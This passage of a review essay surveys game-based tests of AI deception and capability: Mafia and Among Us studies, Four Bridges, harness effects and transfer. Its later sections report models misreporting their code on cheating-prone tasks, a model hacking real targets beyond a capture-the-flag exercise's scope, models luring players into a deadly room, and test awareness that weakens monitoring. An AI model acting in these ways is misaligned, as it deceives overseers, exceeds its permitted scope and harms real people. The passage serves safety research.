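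### Are models harder to catch than people?

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, reach a more worrying conclusion about models' ability to deceive. They ran 35 games of Mafia with ten GPT-4o players, two of them mafia, and compared them with 28 games between people recruited online. They used GPT-4 Turbo to predict the two mafia players from each transcript, with the roles removed.

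It correctly named at least one of them in 52.3% of the model transcripts and 58.6% of the human ones. It named both in 8.1% of the model transcripts and 12.6% of the human ones. Random guessing would name at least one about 38% of the time in the model games and 40% in the human games. Kao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o deceives better than people do.

The evidence for this is weak. The averages include the same game several times, because GPT-4 Turbo read a transcript of each game up to the end of day 1, then another up to the end of day 2, and so on. The 111 model transcripts come from 35 games and the 87 human transcripts from 28. A six-point gap could easily be chance even if every transcript were independent. By day 4, the gap had reversed. GPT-4 Turbo found at least one mafia member in 78% of the model games and 62.5% of the human games, though only 17 games lasted that long.

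The two sets of transcripts also differed greatly in length. GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words and people's averaged six. That works out to nearly 30,000 words per game for the models and about 430 for people. Kao and colleagues argue that length wasn't a problem, because the detector did better on later days, when it had more to read. But later days also bring new votes and deaths, which could help the detector even if the extra text made its task harder.

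More fundamentally, the detector can fail even if the mafia are not good at deception. The same model played every role, so innocent players and mafia wrote in much the same style. In one game, GPT-4 Turbo accused an innocent player of subtly suggesting that others were steering the conversation. If innocent players also behave like this, the mafia become harder to find without doing anything clever. A fairer comparison would put people and models in the same games, with the same opponents and detector.

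### Words and actions

Talk may matter less than text games make it seem. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built MineAmongUs, a version of Among Us set in Minecraft's three-dimensional world. The players are models that process images as well as text. Six crewmates and two impostors move around, complete tasks and attack each other, then hold meetings to talk and vote.

Two of the researchers drew up a list of 23 kinds of deceptive behaviour from 48 recorded games. Some are actions, such as pretending to do a task, waiting until there are no witnesses before killing, or running from the body. Others are verbal, such as inventing an alibi or accusing the accuser. A language model then used this list to label many more games.

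In the first experiment, which covered 192 games, impostor wins correlated most strongly with actions: killing without witnesses (0.43), fleeing after a kill (0.41) and deliberately not reporting a body (0.27). The highest correlation for a verbal tactic was 0.21, for turning another player's words to the impostor's advantage.

The game's rules partly explain this result. Impostors usually win by killing crewmates, so any measure that counts kills will correlate with winning, whether or not the impostors deceived anyone. Meetings also mattered little. Crewmates won 105 games, seven by voting out the impostors and 98 by completing their tasks. Because crewmates hardly ever caught an impostor, impostors had little reason to talk convincingly. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that some of the behaviour they label as deception may just be competent play.

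The second experiment compared 12 models over 1,152 games, with one model controlling both impostors and another controlling all the crewmates. Gemini 3 Flash was the best impostor, winning 70.8% of its games, and the two weakest models won 36.5%. Models that did well as impostors also tended to do well as crewmates, with a correlation of 0.71. Crewmates can win by finishing tasks without detecting an impostor, so this correlation doesn't necessarily contradict the gap between deception and detection in the text version.

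The language model labelled only the half of these games in which the model playing the impostors was among the three best or three worst in that role. The best three pretended to do tasks 6.6 times as often as the worst three, although Kimi K2.5, the second-best impostor, relied more on false statements. In the first experiment, however, faking more tasks had almost no correlation with winning (-0.07). Six models are too few to show whether faking tasks helps an impostor or whether better players just do more of it.

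A model's success as an impostor can also depend heavily on the harness, including what information it gives the model and its opponents. With GPT-4.1 mini on both sides, changing how the crewmates remembered events and made plans cut the impostors' win rate from 60% to 25%. Impostors made no kills in ten games when they were limited to what they could see from where they stood. In the main experiments, the researchers gave all players a map with everyone's last known position.

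### Why the findings conflict

Studies disagree most clearly about how often models tell outright lies. Milkowski and Weninger classified 2.2% of deceptive statements as falsification and 91.2% as equivocation. The counts from the first MineAmongUs experiment put about 92% of verbal deceptions under falsification and 1.4% under equivocation. Both studies took their categories from the same theory of deception between people.

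Different definitions probably explain much of the reversal. Ahn and colleagues count every counter-accusation by an impostor as falsification, and these make up over a third of the verbal total. Gemini might have classed many of them as vague, especially if they were phrased as suspicions. The models also differed. Llama 3.2 mostly made suggestions about what to do next, while GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3.6 often built a false story. Applying the same labels to both sets of transcripts would show how much each factor contributes.

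The studies also differ in whether talk could affect the result at all.

| Study | What counts as successful deception | Could talk sway the opponents? |
|---|---|---|
| Light and colleagues | winning in an evil role | no, scripted players ignored it |
| Golechha and Garriga-Alonso | winning as an impostor | yes, but kills and tasks also decided games |
| Curvo | surviving as a traitor | yes, it was the main way to win |
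| Bauer | a judge failing to identify the role | apparently not, though the judge read the messages |
| Kao and colleagues | a detector failing to name the mafia | yes, through the vote |
| Ahn and colleagues | deceptive acts that go with winning | yes, but votes rarely caught impostors |

A finding that words matter less than actions is unsurprising in a game where votes seldom remove an impostor. It would not carry over to a game like The Traitors, where traitors can only talk and vote during the day.

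Bauer measures deception differently from Kao and colleagues, and the two studies seem to disagree about whether models deceive well. Bauer's strongest evidence against the models is that they harm their own side's position and leak their reasoning, but both are partly failures of strategy or software. Kao and colleagues measure only whether a reader can pick out the mafia, and a model could play badly and still be hard to identify. The two studies also tested different models, and neither included a leading model from 2026, so they can't show how well current models deceive.

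The best way to isolate the effect of discussion is still O'Gara's 2023 method of running the game with and without it. Players who had seen the murder knew who the killer was, so discussion could only mislead them. When GPT-3 Curie played these witnesses, 82% voted for the killer without discussion and 70% after it. GPT-3.5's witnesses always voted correctly. Players who had seen nothing were more likely to vote for the killer after discussion, because they could learn from the witnesses. A win rate would have combined these two effects, and in these games the benefit of sharing information was larger. With GPT-3 Curie, the players banished the killer in 33% of games without discussion and 55% with it.

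## How do engine tests, adversarial suites and hidden-role games differ in what they can detect?

To identify a lie, a tester has to compare what a model said with the facts and with what the model knew. Existing tests record different parts of this information because their designers were looking for different failures. The table compares the published designs of five tests. It is not an experimental comparison, since the five studies used different models and tasks.

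| Test | Model's position | Who keeps the true state | Who opposes the model | What is hidden from whom | Does misleading others pay? | What is scored, and by whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPGBench | game engine | the model, with a program checking | nobody; the player acts at random | some variables, from the player | no | events and numbers, by a program; the story, by GPT-4o |
| CoC-Seduce | game master making one ruling | the test, in a written description | a player with a prewritten argument | nothing, from the model | only for the player | the ruling, against answers people checked |
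| Squid Game | competitor | the harness | other models, in four of six levels | depends on the level | in some levels, such as the Final | survival, by programs, an LLM judge and some people |
| Kaggle Game Arena | competitor, sometimes with a secret role | the game software | other models | cards in poker, roles in Werewolf | in poker and Werewolf | wins, draws and chips, by the rules |
| Among Us sandbox | impostor or crewmate | the simulator | other models | the impostors' identities, from the crewmates | yes, for impostors | wins, by the rules; lies and deception, by GPT-4o mini |

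Hidden information doesn't always give a player a chance to deceive. The Squid Game benchmark lists five of its six levels as having asymmetric information, but in Red-Green Light, the only thing hidden from the model seems to be when the next interruption will come, and the model has no rival to mislead. In CoC-Seduce, the player tries to mislead the model, which already has the correct information. CoC-Seduce therefore classes a wrong ruling as an adjudication error, not a safety violation.

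### What a game engine may hide

A model acting as the game engine has to apply the rules truthfully while keeping some facts from the player, such as the murderer's identity early in a mystery. A model competing in an adversarial game needs only to win within the rules, and a model with a hidden role gains by making others believe something false.

A game engine can withhold a fact from a player without trying to deceive them. Suppose a player glances at a trapped chest and asks whether it is safe. The narrator can conceal the trap by answering "You see nothing unusual," but "The chest has no trap" would be false, and a player who relied on it could fairly complain. Characters in the story may still lie, and a suspect who tells the player's detective that the chest is safe may be part of a well-run game. A test of an engine's honesty would therefore need to separate the narrator's statements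 from the characters'.

RPGBench's game files list hidden variables separately from visible ones, but Yu and colleagues note that the distinction has no effect on the evaluation. The two hidden variables that every game must have only record whether the player has won or lost, so some games may contain no real secrets. The random player also couldn't exploit a secret that the model revealed.

SocialGym, by He and colleagues, measures concealment more directly. In Chameleon, most players know a secret word and give clues to show that they know it, while one player tries to blend in without knowing it. SocialGym measured how often the players who knew the word kept it out of their clues. Across ten models, this rate correlated at 0.85 with scores on FANToM, a test of reasoning about what other people know, and at no more than 0.51 with scores on two tests of general knowledge. Stronger models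 kept the word out of their clues but often named it in the discussion afterwards, so the result depends on which part of the game the researchers examine. A similar search for the murderer's name could catch a game engine that reveals it too early, but would miss one that gives the answer away in other words.

### The missing key

Suppose the game state places a key in the study, and a model says "the key was never in this room".

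If the model is running an RPGBench game, the mechanics check would miss the mistake because it doesn't read the narration. GPT-4o does read it, but checks it only against a list of facts about the main character, so it would catch the contradiction only if the key was on that list. The player might spend the rest of the game searching other rooms.

An arena would count only the result. If the statement sent a rival to the wrong room and the model won, its rating would rise just as much as if it had won by searching faster. If the rival ignored the statement and won, the model's rating would fall, although the statement was equally false. Game Arena stores much of the information needed to look beyond the result, but its ratings use none of it. According to Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, the Werewolf software logs every message, vote and use of a special ability, along with which players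 could see it. The models also write private reasoning.

A hidden-role test could log a lie if it had evidence that the speaker knew the truth. Suppose a model makes a statement about where a key is, and the simulator can establish that the statement is false. If the model picked up the key two turns earlier, a lie is the obvious explanation. If it never entered the study where the key was, it may have been guessing. If it saw the key long ago and the harness has since dropped that observation from its prompt, the statement could be an honest mistake. A tester would need to know both where the key was and what was still in the model's prompt.

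### Mistakes that look like lies

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso define a lie as intentional, but they told GPT-4o mini that lying is "purely about factual correctness, not strategy", so a crewmate who misremembers a room would count as lying.

Such mistakes can be common. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) presents AmongUs-X, which builds on earlier text versions of the game and checks players' alibis against the simulator's log. Crewmates, who have no reason to lie, had a hallucination rate of 26.3% before Mirakhor added a validator for their speech and 7.8% afterwards. Yet Golechha and Garriga-Alonso report that crewmates almost never lie. Their models may have made fewer mistakes, or GPT-4o mini may have missed them or rated them leniently because it had been told the speaker was a crewmate.

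*Telling FIBS* (2026) separates the speaker's role from the truth of the statement, using 6,464 statements from the Among Us sandbox. A judge model labels each statement true or false given what the speaker knew, and only statements that get the same label in two passes are kept. Both roles make true and false statements, so a lie detector can't do well just by recognising the impostor. This addresses a weakness of the earlier probe results. Crewmates lie so rarely that all 1,616 of their false statements came from replaying a situation with an added instruction to assert a specific falsehood. These instructed lies may differ from ones a model comes up with itself.

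The set also excludes statements that mislead without asserting anything false. Milkowski and Weninger found that impostors mostly equivocated rather than lied outright, so this exclusion could leave out much of the deception in a game.

Researchers also disagree about using a model's own account of its intentions. In MineAmongUs, Ahn and colleagues have impostors explain the purpose of many of their actions in a private line. This helps in judging acts such as standing at a task station, which look the same whether the player is working or pretending. But a model could write a misleading explanation, especially if it knows it is being recorded. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) leaves private thoughts out of its scoring for that reason.

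### Winning without deceiving anyone

An impostor in Among Us can win by hiding until time runs out. To distinguish hiding from deception, Mirakhor asked players what they believed about one another before and after each discussion. Comparing their answers can show whether an impostor's words changed anyone's mind. The benchmark covered 21 models and more than 8,700 games.

When different models played each other, ratings based on wins correlated at 0.81 with skill at detecting impostors. For impostors, the ratings correlated at 0.47 with survival and only 0.22 with deception. Such ratings are a poor substitute for measuring deception, since they account for about 5% of the variation in measured deception. Mirakhor's conclusion that they miss deception entirely is a little too strong, because with about 20 models a measured correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true value from about -0.25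 to 0.6.

Adding an LLM judge doesn't necessarily reveal more than the game's result. In SocialGym, a judge's general scores for social skill agreed with the result in 92.5% of comparisons between players, so they added little to the win rate. The judge's scores for keeping secrets were more informative, correlating at about 0.7 with tests of theory of mind and privacy and at about 0.1 with tests of general knowledge. Asking a judge about one specific behaviour therefore seems more useful than asking for an overall grade.

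### When silence counts as deception

Four Bridges shows how much a test's results can depend on how it treats silence. Four models choose between four rooms, three with food and one called the death room. A model alone in a food room scores 2 points, two models sharing one get 1 each, and larger groups get nothing. A model in the death room loses a point. One model is told which room is the death room, and the others don't know that anyone has been told. The prompt contains no instruction for the informed model to deceive.

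Casey and colleagues ran 392 games with eight frontier models from 2026 and classed the informed model's behaviour as deceptive in 73% of them. Only one game was classed as involving a false statement about a room or the model's own knowledge. In most of the others, the informed model either proposed the death room to someone or was classed as Withheld, which covers staying silent or endorsing a plan that puts another player in the death room. Grok 4.6 was classed as Withheld in 69% of its games. A test that recorded only false statements might have found almost no deception.

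Whether withholding information is deceptive is debatable. Casey and colleagues count a model as deceptive if it neither shares the information nor uses it to help the others. But the prompt asked every model to maximise its own score and described the informed model's knowledge as secret. Poker players conceal their hands, and few people would call that deceptive. Proposing the death room to another player, as Claude Opus 5 did in 90% of its games, is a much clearer case of deception. The paper reports each category separately, so readers who prefer a narrower definition can exclude the cases where the model only stayed silent.

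Game results differed little between honest and deceptive models. The informed model got a food room to itself in 91% of games, with little difference between kinds of behaviour. When it named the death room, at least one other player still entered that room in 81% of games, because the others often doubted the warning. The figure was 95% when it didn't name the room. In another version, all the players knew that one of them had the information, and the share of honest games in which someone entered the death room fell from 88% to 0.4%. The outcome depended heavily on whether the listeners had a reason to believe the speaker, and a score based on results would have credited or blamed the speaker for their trust or doubt.

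### What a combined test would cost

Four Bridges already combines a verifiable state, opposing players and labels for individual statements. The game server records the rooms and messages. Three judge models label each message without knowing the speaker's role, which room is deadly or how the game ended, so they can't mark a player as deceptive just for being the informed one, as a judge that knew the roles might. Fixed rules then combine the labels with the recorded facts. For example, "Let's take the red room" is harmless on its own but counts as luring if the speaker knew the red room was deadly.

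This works well with a single hidden fact. A detective story might have dozens, and someone would have to write rules for each. Even in this small game, the software sometimes cut off long messages or delivered them late. The researchers therefore classified both what the informed model wrote and what the others received, and the two versions differed in 13 of the 392 games.

Labelling games costs much less than playing them. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso spent about $2,000 on 2,054 games, or about a dollar each, while having GPT-4o mini judge 400 games cost $2. Casey and colleagues report that grading cost about $35 per sweep, or about nine cents a game if a sweep means 392 games. Human checking is harder to scale. Three people classified 24 of the games and agreed with the automatically assigned category 85% of the time on average.

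Extra controls can also change the behaviour under study. Mirakhor's validator makes false statements easier to interpret by removing many honest mistakes, but the validator also partly shapes the speech that remains. Asking players whom they suspect may make them more suspicious. When opponents are live, each model faces different arguments. CoC-Seduce avoids this problem by giving every model the same prewritten statements, but its player can't respond to a refusal.

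The same features could improve tests of game engines. The judge in CriticaLLM, the automated game master by Berlaimont and colleagues, could stop a player from using a key they don't have. But it checks only what players write, so the game master could still tell them that the key was never there. A fuller test would also check the game master's narration and record who may know each fact, as Game Arena's Werewolf log does for events. If a player asked probing questions, the test could distinguish between the game master contradicting the game state, revealing a secret and accepting a player's false claim.

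A test that fails a whole game for a single contradiction would need a very accurate judge. Ten rounds of RPGBench narration come to at least 2,000 words, or about 130 sentences. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of sentences, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 73% of faultless games at least once. To make the test fair, a person would have to review the flags before failing a game.

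## Do game results predict behaviour outside the game?

A game score describes how one model, with one harness, played one game. People usually want to know something broader, such as whether the model can plan or whether it is likely to deceive its users. The score supports such conclusions only if the model earned it itself, without relying on familiar strategies. The model must also behave the same way when no rules encourage it to and when it doesn't think anyone is testing it.

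### How much of the score comes from the harness?

*lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six popular video games, using a harness whose parts the tester can switch on and off. A perception module describes the screen in text, for example "Box at (2,3)". A memory module supplies recent moves and written lessons from earlier mistakes. The tester can also choose whether the model reasons at length before each move.

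The preprint *lmgame-Bench* (2025) gives results for 13 models from spring 2025. Three accept only text, so only ten could play both with and without the harness. The table shows some of those ten models' scores, first without the harness and then with it.

| Model | Sokoban | Tetris | Candy Crush | Ace Attorney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 → 8.0 | 31.0 → 42.0 | 106 → 647 | 8 → 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 → 4.3 | 12.3 → 23.3 | 177 → 416 | 8 → 7 |
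| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 → 2.3 | 13.0 → 16.3 | 126 → 484 | 3 → 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 → 0 | 14.7 → 14.0 | 59 → 147 | 0 → 0 |
| Random play | 0 | 10.2 | 117 | 0 |

With the harness, 86.7% of runs did better than random play, compared with 60% without it. In Candy Crush, the harness took o3 from slightly below random play to the highest score of all 13 models, though the preprint reports only one run of o3 in that game.

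Different modules helped in different games. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the perception module alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 1.0 to 6.0, while the memory module alone made no difference. In the number puzzle 2048, memory raised GPT-4o's score from 70 to 107, which is only roughly the level of random play (about 100).

The harness also used o3, another strong model, to write the memory module's lessons and to describe the screen in Super Mario Bros. and Ace Attorney. A weaker model's score with the harness therefore partly reflects o3's work.

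The choice of harness still affects the newest models' scores. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 20 new text games, scored on a common scale. With OpenCode, a general-purpose coding harness, GPT-5.6-SOL averaged a best score of 57.0, eighth of 11 models. With OpenAI's Codex harness it reached 74.3, which would have put it fourth. Claude Opus 5 ranged from 50.7 with one memory method to 81.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code.

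One reply is that people also use models through harnesses, so a score for the two together may predict real use better than a score for the model alone. This is a good argument when the test harness is like the one people use. Programmers use Claude Code at work, so a result obtained with it is evidence about a system they might use. But a module that reads box positions directly from a game's software has no equivalent in a task where the model must work from a photograph.

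### Familiar games and new ones

All six games in *lmgame-Bench* are famous, and Hu and colleagues checked two for contamination. In Ace Attorney, a courtroom game, the models whose output most resembled fan transcripts published online tended to score highest. When the researchers hid the names, reworded the text and required the models to reason, this correlation disappeared, and the ranking instead followed a judge's ratings of the models' reasoning. In Super Mario Bros., a few models could partly put shuffled frames back in order, but this ability did not correlate with their scores.

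They did not run such checks on the other four games, arguing that these have too many possible positions for memorising some of them to matter. That rules out an effect from memorised positions, but a model could still have memorised strategies, such as keeping the largest tile in a corner in 2048.

Changing a game's rules is a better check. *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models did well on known games but failed on variations of them. *VideoGameBench* (2025) kept three of its ten games secret, while *GVGAI-LLM*, by Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), made new arcade-style games easy to produce by using a special language to describe them.

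Learn2Play Bench goes further by hiding the rules of newly designed games. In one game, the player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch rather than by working hard. The model gets a goal and a list of valid actions, and has to learn the rules from the results of its actions. It plays each game five times, or ten for the five hardest, and can use what it learned in earlier attempts. The table gives averages over the 20 games. Learning gain is the average score in the last two or three attempts minus the average in the first two or three.

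| Player | Best score | Average score | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| GPT-5 mini, OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Best human record in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Best five human records in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |

The strongest models learned from experience. When Claude Opus 5 kept no memory between attempts, its learning gain was -5.1, so practice effects or luck cannot explain its improvement in the other conditions.

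The paper's main comparison, that top human players score higher than any model, favours the humans. Each game had 21 to 30 human players, all college students. The top human score of 84.3 comes from picking the best record in each game afterwards, while the models' scores are averages over independent trials. A fairer reading is that Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the average of roughly the top fifth of the students.

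People explored more than the agents. In games that stayed the same between attempts, the average similarity between consecutive attempts was 0.54 for people and 0.66 for agents. After a lower score, people set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. In a game about combining ingredients into gems, Opus 5 failed several times in one run, concluded that more valuable gems were impossible, and kept repeating recipes it had already found.

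### Can models write games but not play them?

Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University (NYU), argued in 2026 that language models can write a playable game from a single prompt but cannot play one. He had adapted a long-running games benchmark for language models, and said of them in the NYU interview *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them."

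NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarises a longer paper by Togelius and colleagues. Language models learn from text, which contains few records of game positions and the moves that followed. When they succeed at a well-known game, they often depend on a harness built for it, and their performance drops sharply without it. They also lack ways to build up knowledge over a long period of play. Togelius and colleagues conclude that a system that can't handle a new video game is unlikely to cope with the real world.

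The *lmgame-Bench* results support the point about harnesses, at least for models from early 2025. Learn2Play Bench contradicts the claim that models cannot learn an unfamiliar game, using general coding harnesses rather than ones built for each game. Frontier models also succeeded in most attempts at Jin and colleagues' newly written text environments.

The first half of the argument also needs qualifying. Models can write simple playable games, but Dong and colleagues' automated player rarely finished the larger games that coding agents built.

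However, the new games in these tests are short, use text and wait for the player to act. Togelius sets a much higher standard. According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, a model would have to win the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store without training on any of them, in about the time a person would need. Google DeepMind describes its SIMA 2 model as progress towards playing unfamiliar 3D games, but Togelius and colleagues consider such models well short of a human player. Results from text games aren't enough to predict how a model would do on Togelius's test, because fast graphics and tens of hours of play add further difficulties.

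The step from games to the real world is the weakest part of the argument. Models that did badly at video games were already writing useful software. Togelius and colleagues explain this by treating programming as a kind of game, with clear rules and quick feedback, that models have practised extensively. If so, failure at a new video game is weak evidence of how a model will do at work that resembles programming, which includes much of what people use models for. It would better predict failure at work with unclear goals and slow feedback.

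### Do skills carry over?

Even a small change within a game can interfere with learning. In half of the Learn2Play games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts while the rule stays the same. Li, Qiu and colleagues compared these with versions that did not change. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose by 4.90 points per attempt when the game stayed the same and by 2.23 when it changed. Claude Opus 5's gain fell much less, from 4.10 to 3.51. In one run, GPT-5 mini kept choosing a king's dishes by their position on the menu and ignored what earlier choices had revealed about his tastes.

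Hu and colleagues compared eight models' game scores with their scores on 20 benchmarks that weren't games. Sokoban rankings correlated with rankings on mathematics and coding benchmarks, and Ace Attorney rankings correlated with rankings on language benchmarks. For each game, they also fitted a formula that predicted a model's results from its scores on five kinds of benchmark. The predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.93 for Sokoban but only 0.25 for 2048. Each formula had six adjustable numbers and was fitted to only eight models, so even the 0.93 is weak evidence that the formula would work for a new model.

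They also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a simplified version of Sokoban or Tetris and then gave it other tasks.

| Task | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Sokoban board | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Blocksworld planning puzzle, 2D version | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| Blocksworld planning puzzle, text version | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| WebShop, simulated online shopping | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
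| GSM8K, school mathematics | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD, database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Hu and colleagues take the shopping result as a sign that skills from grid games can help with real-world decisions. The model may instead have learned how to act over many turns. All the tasks used the same prompt format as the training, which would help a model that had simply got used to it. Training a model on a trivial game with the same format would distinguish between these explanations.

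Training on Sokoban greatly improved scores on the 2D planning puzzle but not on the text version, and database scores fell. A company choosing a model for database work would learn little from the model's Sokoban score, and training the model on Sokoban might make it worse at that work.

### When the rules allow lying

Among Us rewards impostors for lying, so a model that lies in that role shows that it can deceive when the task calls for it (capability). This is much weaker evidence about how the model tends to behave unprompted (propensity).

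Suppose half of all models would deceive their users when it was useful and half would not. In a hidden-role game, almost any competent model lies, so suppose the first group does so in 95% of games and the second in 90%. After seeing a model lie in one game, the chance that it belongs to the first group is

$$\frac{0.95\times 0.5}{0.95\times 0.5+0.90\times 0.5}\approx 0.51$$

so the lie is almost no evidence either way. Now suppose that on an ordinary work task, with no permission to lie, the figures are 30% and 2%. One lie there would raise the chance to about 94%.

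peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes a lie of the second kind. On some programming tasks designed to tempt a model to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 reported using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, which hid a real difference in what the code did. The author calls the work tentative because it took only a couple of days. Still, no rule of the task made misreporting part of the job.

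Capability still matters for risk. A developer might argue that a model is safe because it couldn't keep up a deception even if it tried. A strong record as an impostor would undermine that argument, but a weak record would support it only if the model was trying and the harness let it play well. In the Minecraft version of Among Us, changing only the crewmates' harness made the impostors look much weaker.

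Open-ended play can also bring out behaviour that doesn't show up in answers to direct questions. In Four Bridges, Claude Opus 5 usually steered another player towards the death room without being told to deceive anyone. But it was told to maximise its score, so the result measures something between capability and propensity.

In one real incident, a model acted as if the permission it had in a game also applied outside it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a player breaks into a simulated network to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model had internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected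 real people and organisations.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Its answers alone would therefore not have revealed the problem. Other companies' models behaved similarly.

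Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model thinks the setting is simulated. In a hidden-role game, that advice applies best to behaviour outside the rules. The rules allow an impostor to invent an alibi but not to tamper with the software that counts the votes, so the game setting does little to excuse the tampering.

The incident involved hacking, so it doesn't show whether models that deceive well in games also deceive users more. To find out, researchers could give the same models a game and an office task built around the same kind of secret. For instance, a model might know that one of several suppliers is about to fail, but benefit if a colleague chooses that supplier. The comparison would need many models, because with only eight, as in Four Bridges, the two deception rates would have to correlate at about 0.7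 to make chance an unlikely explanation.

### When the model knows it is a test

Safety testers worry that a model may behave well only because it has noticed it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening in the latest models. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test.

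A model may consider that it is being tested without acting on that possibility. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises Anthropic for reporting how often Mythos 5.2 is aware of being tested without estimating how much this changes its behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic examined the model's internal states during its audits and judged that test awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. That figure does not show whether the choices became better or worse.

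Models can behave either better or worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas testers usually fear that models will do better in them. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

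peralice found a large effect from a single added line, which described the task as part of a benchmark that measures "agent behaviour". Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen, because the line also hints at what the benchmark is measuring. It may be the hint that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour.

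Unlike these tests, a game is not presented as real. A model playing Werewolf is supposed to know it is in a game, so AISI's findings don't invalidate its win rate as a measure of how well it plays. But they make it harder to infer from the model's honesty or dishonesty in the game how it would behave at work, where it may think the consequences are real.

AISI's findings apply more directly to tests that read the model's private reasoning, such as the Among Us sandbox, where GPT-4o mini used that reasoning to label lies and deception. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening faster than they had expected. If newer models' written reasoning reveals less about their plans, labels based on it will become less reliable even if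 the models deceive just as often. Labels based on the game's own records, such as a player's actual location, would be less affected.

A model's behaviour in hidden-role games may also depend on what it infers the game is testing. If it treats Werewolf as a test of strategy, it should try to lie well, but if it treats the game as a test of honesty, it might confess or play badly. Researchers could run the same games with an added line describing the test as one or the other, and compare how often the werewolves make false statements. A large difference would mean that the deception score depends partly on the purpose the model infers.
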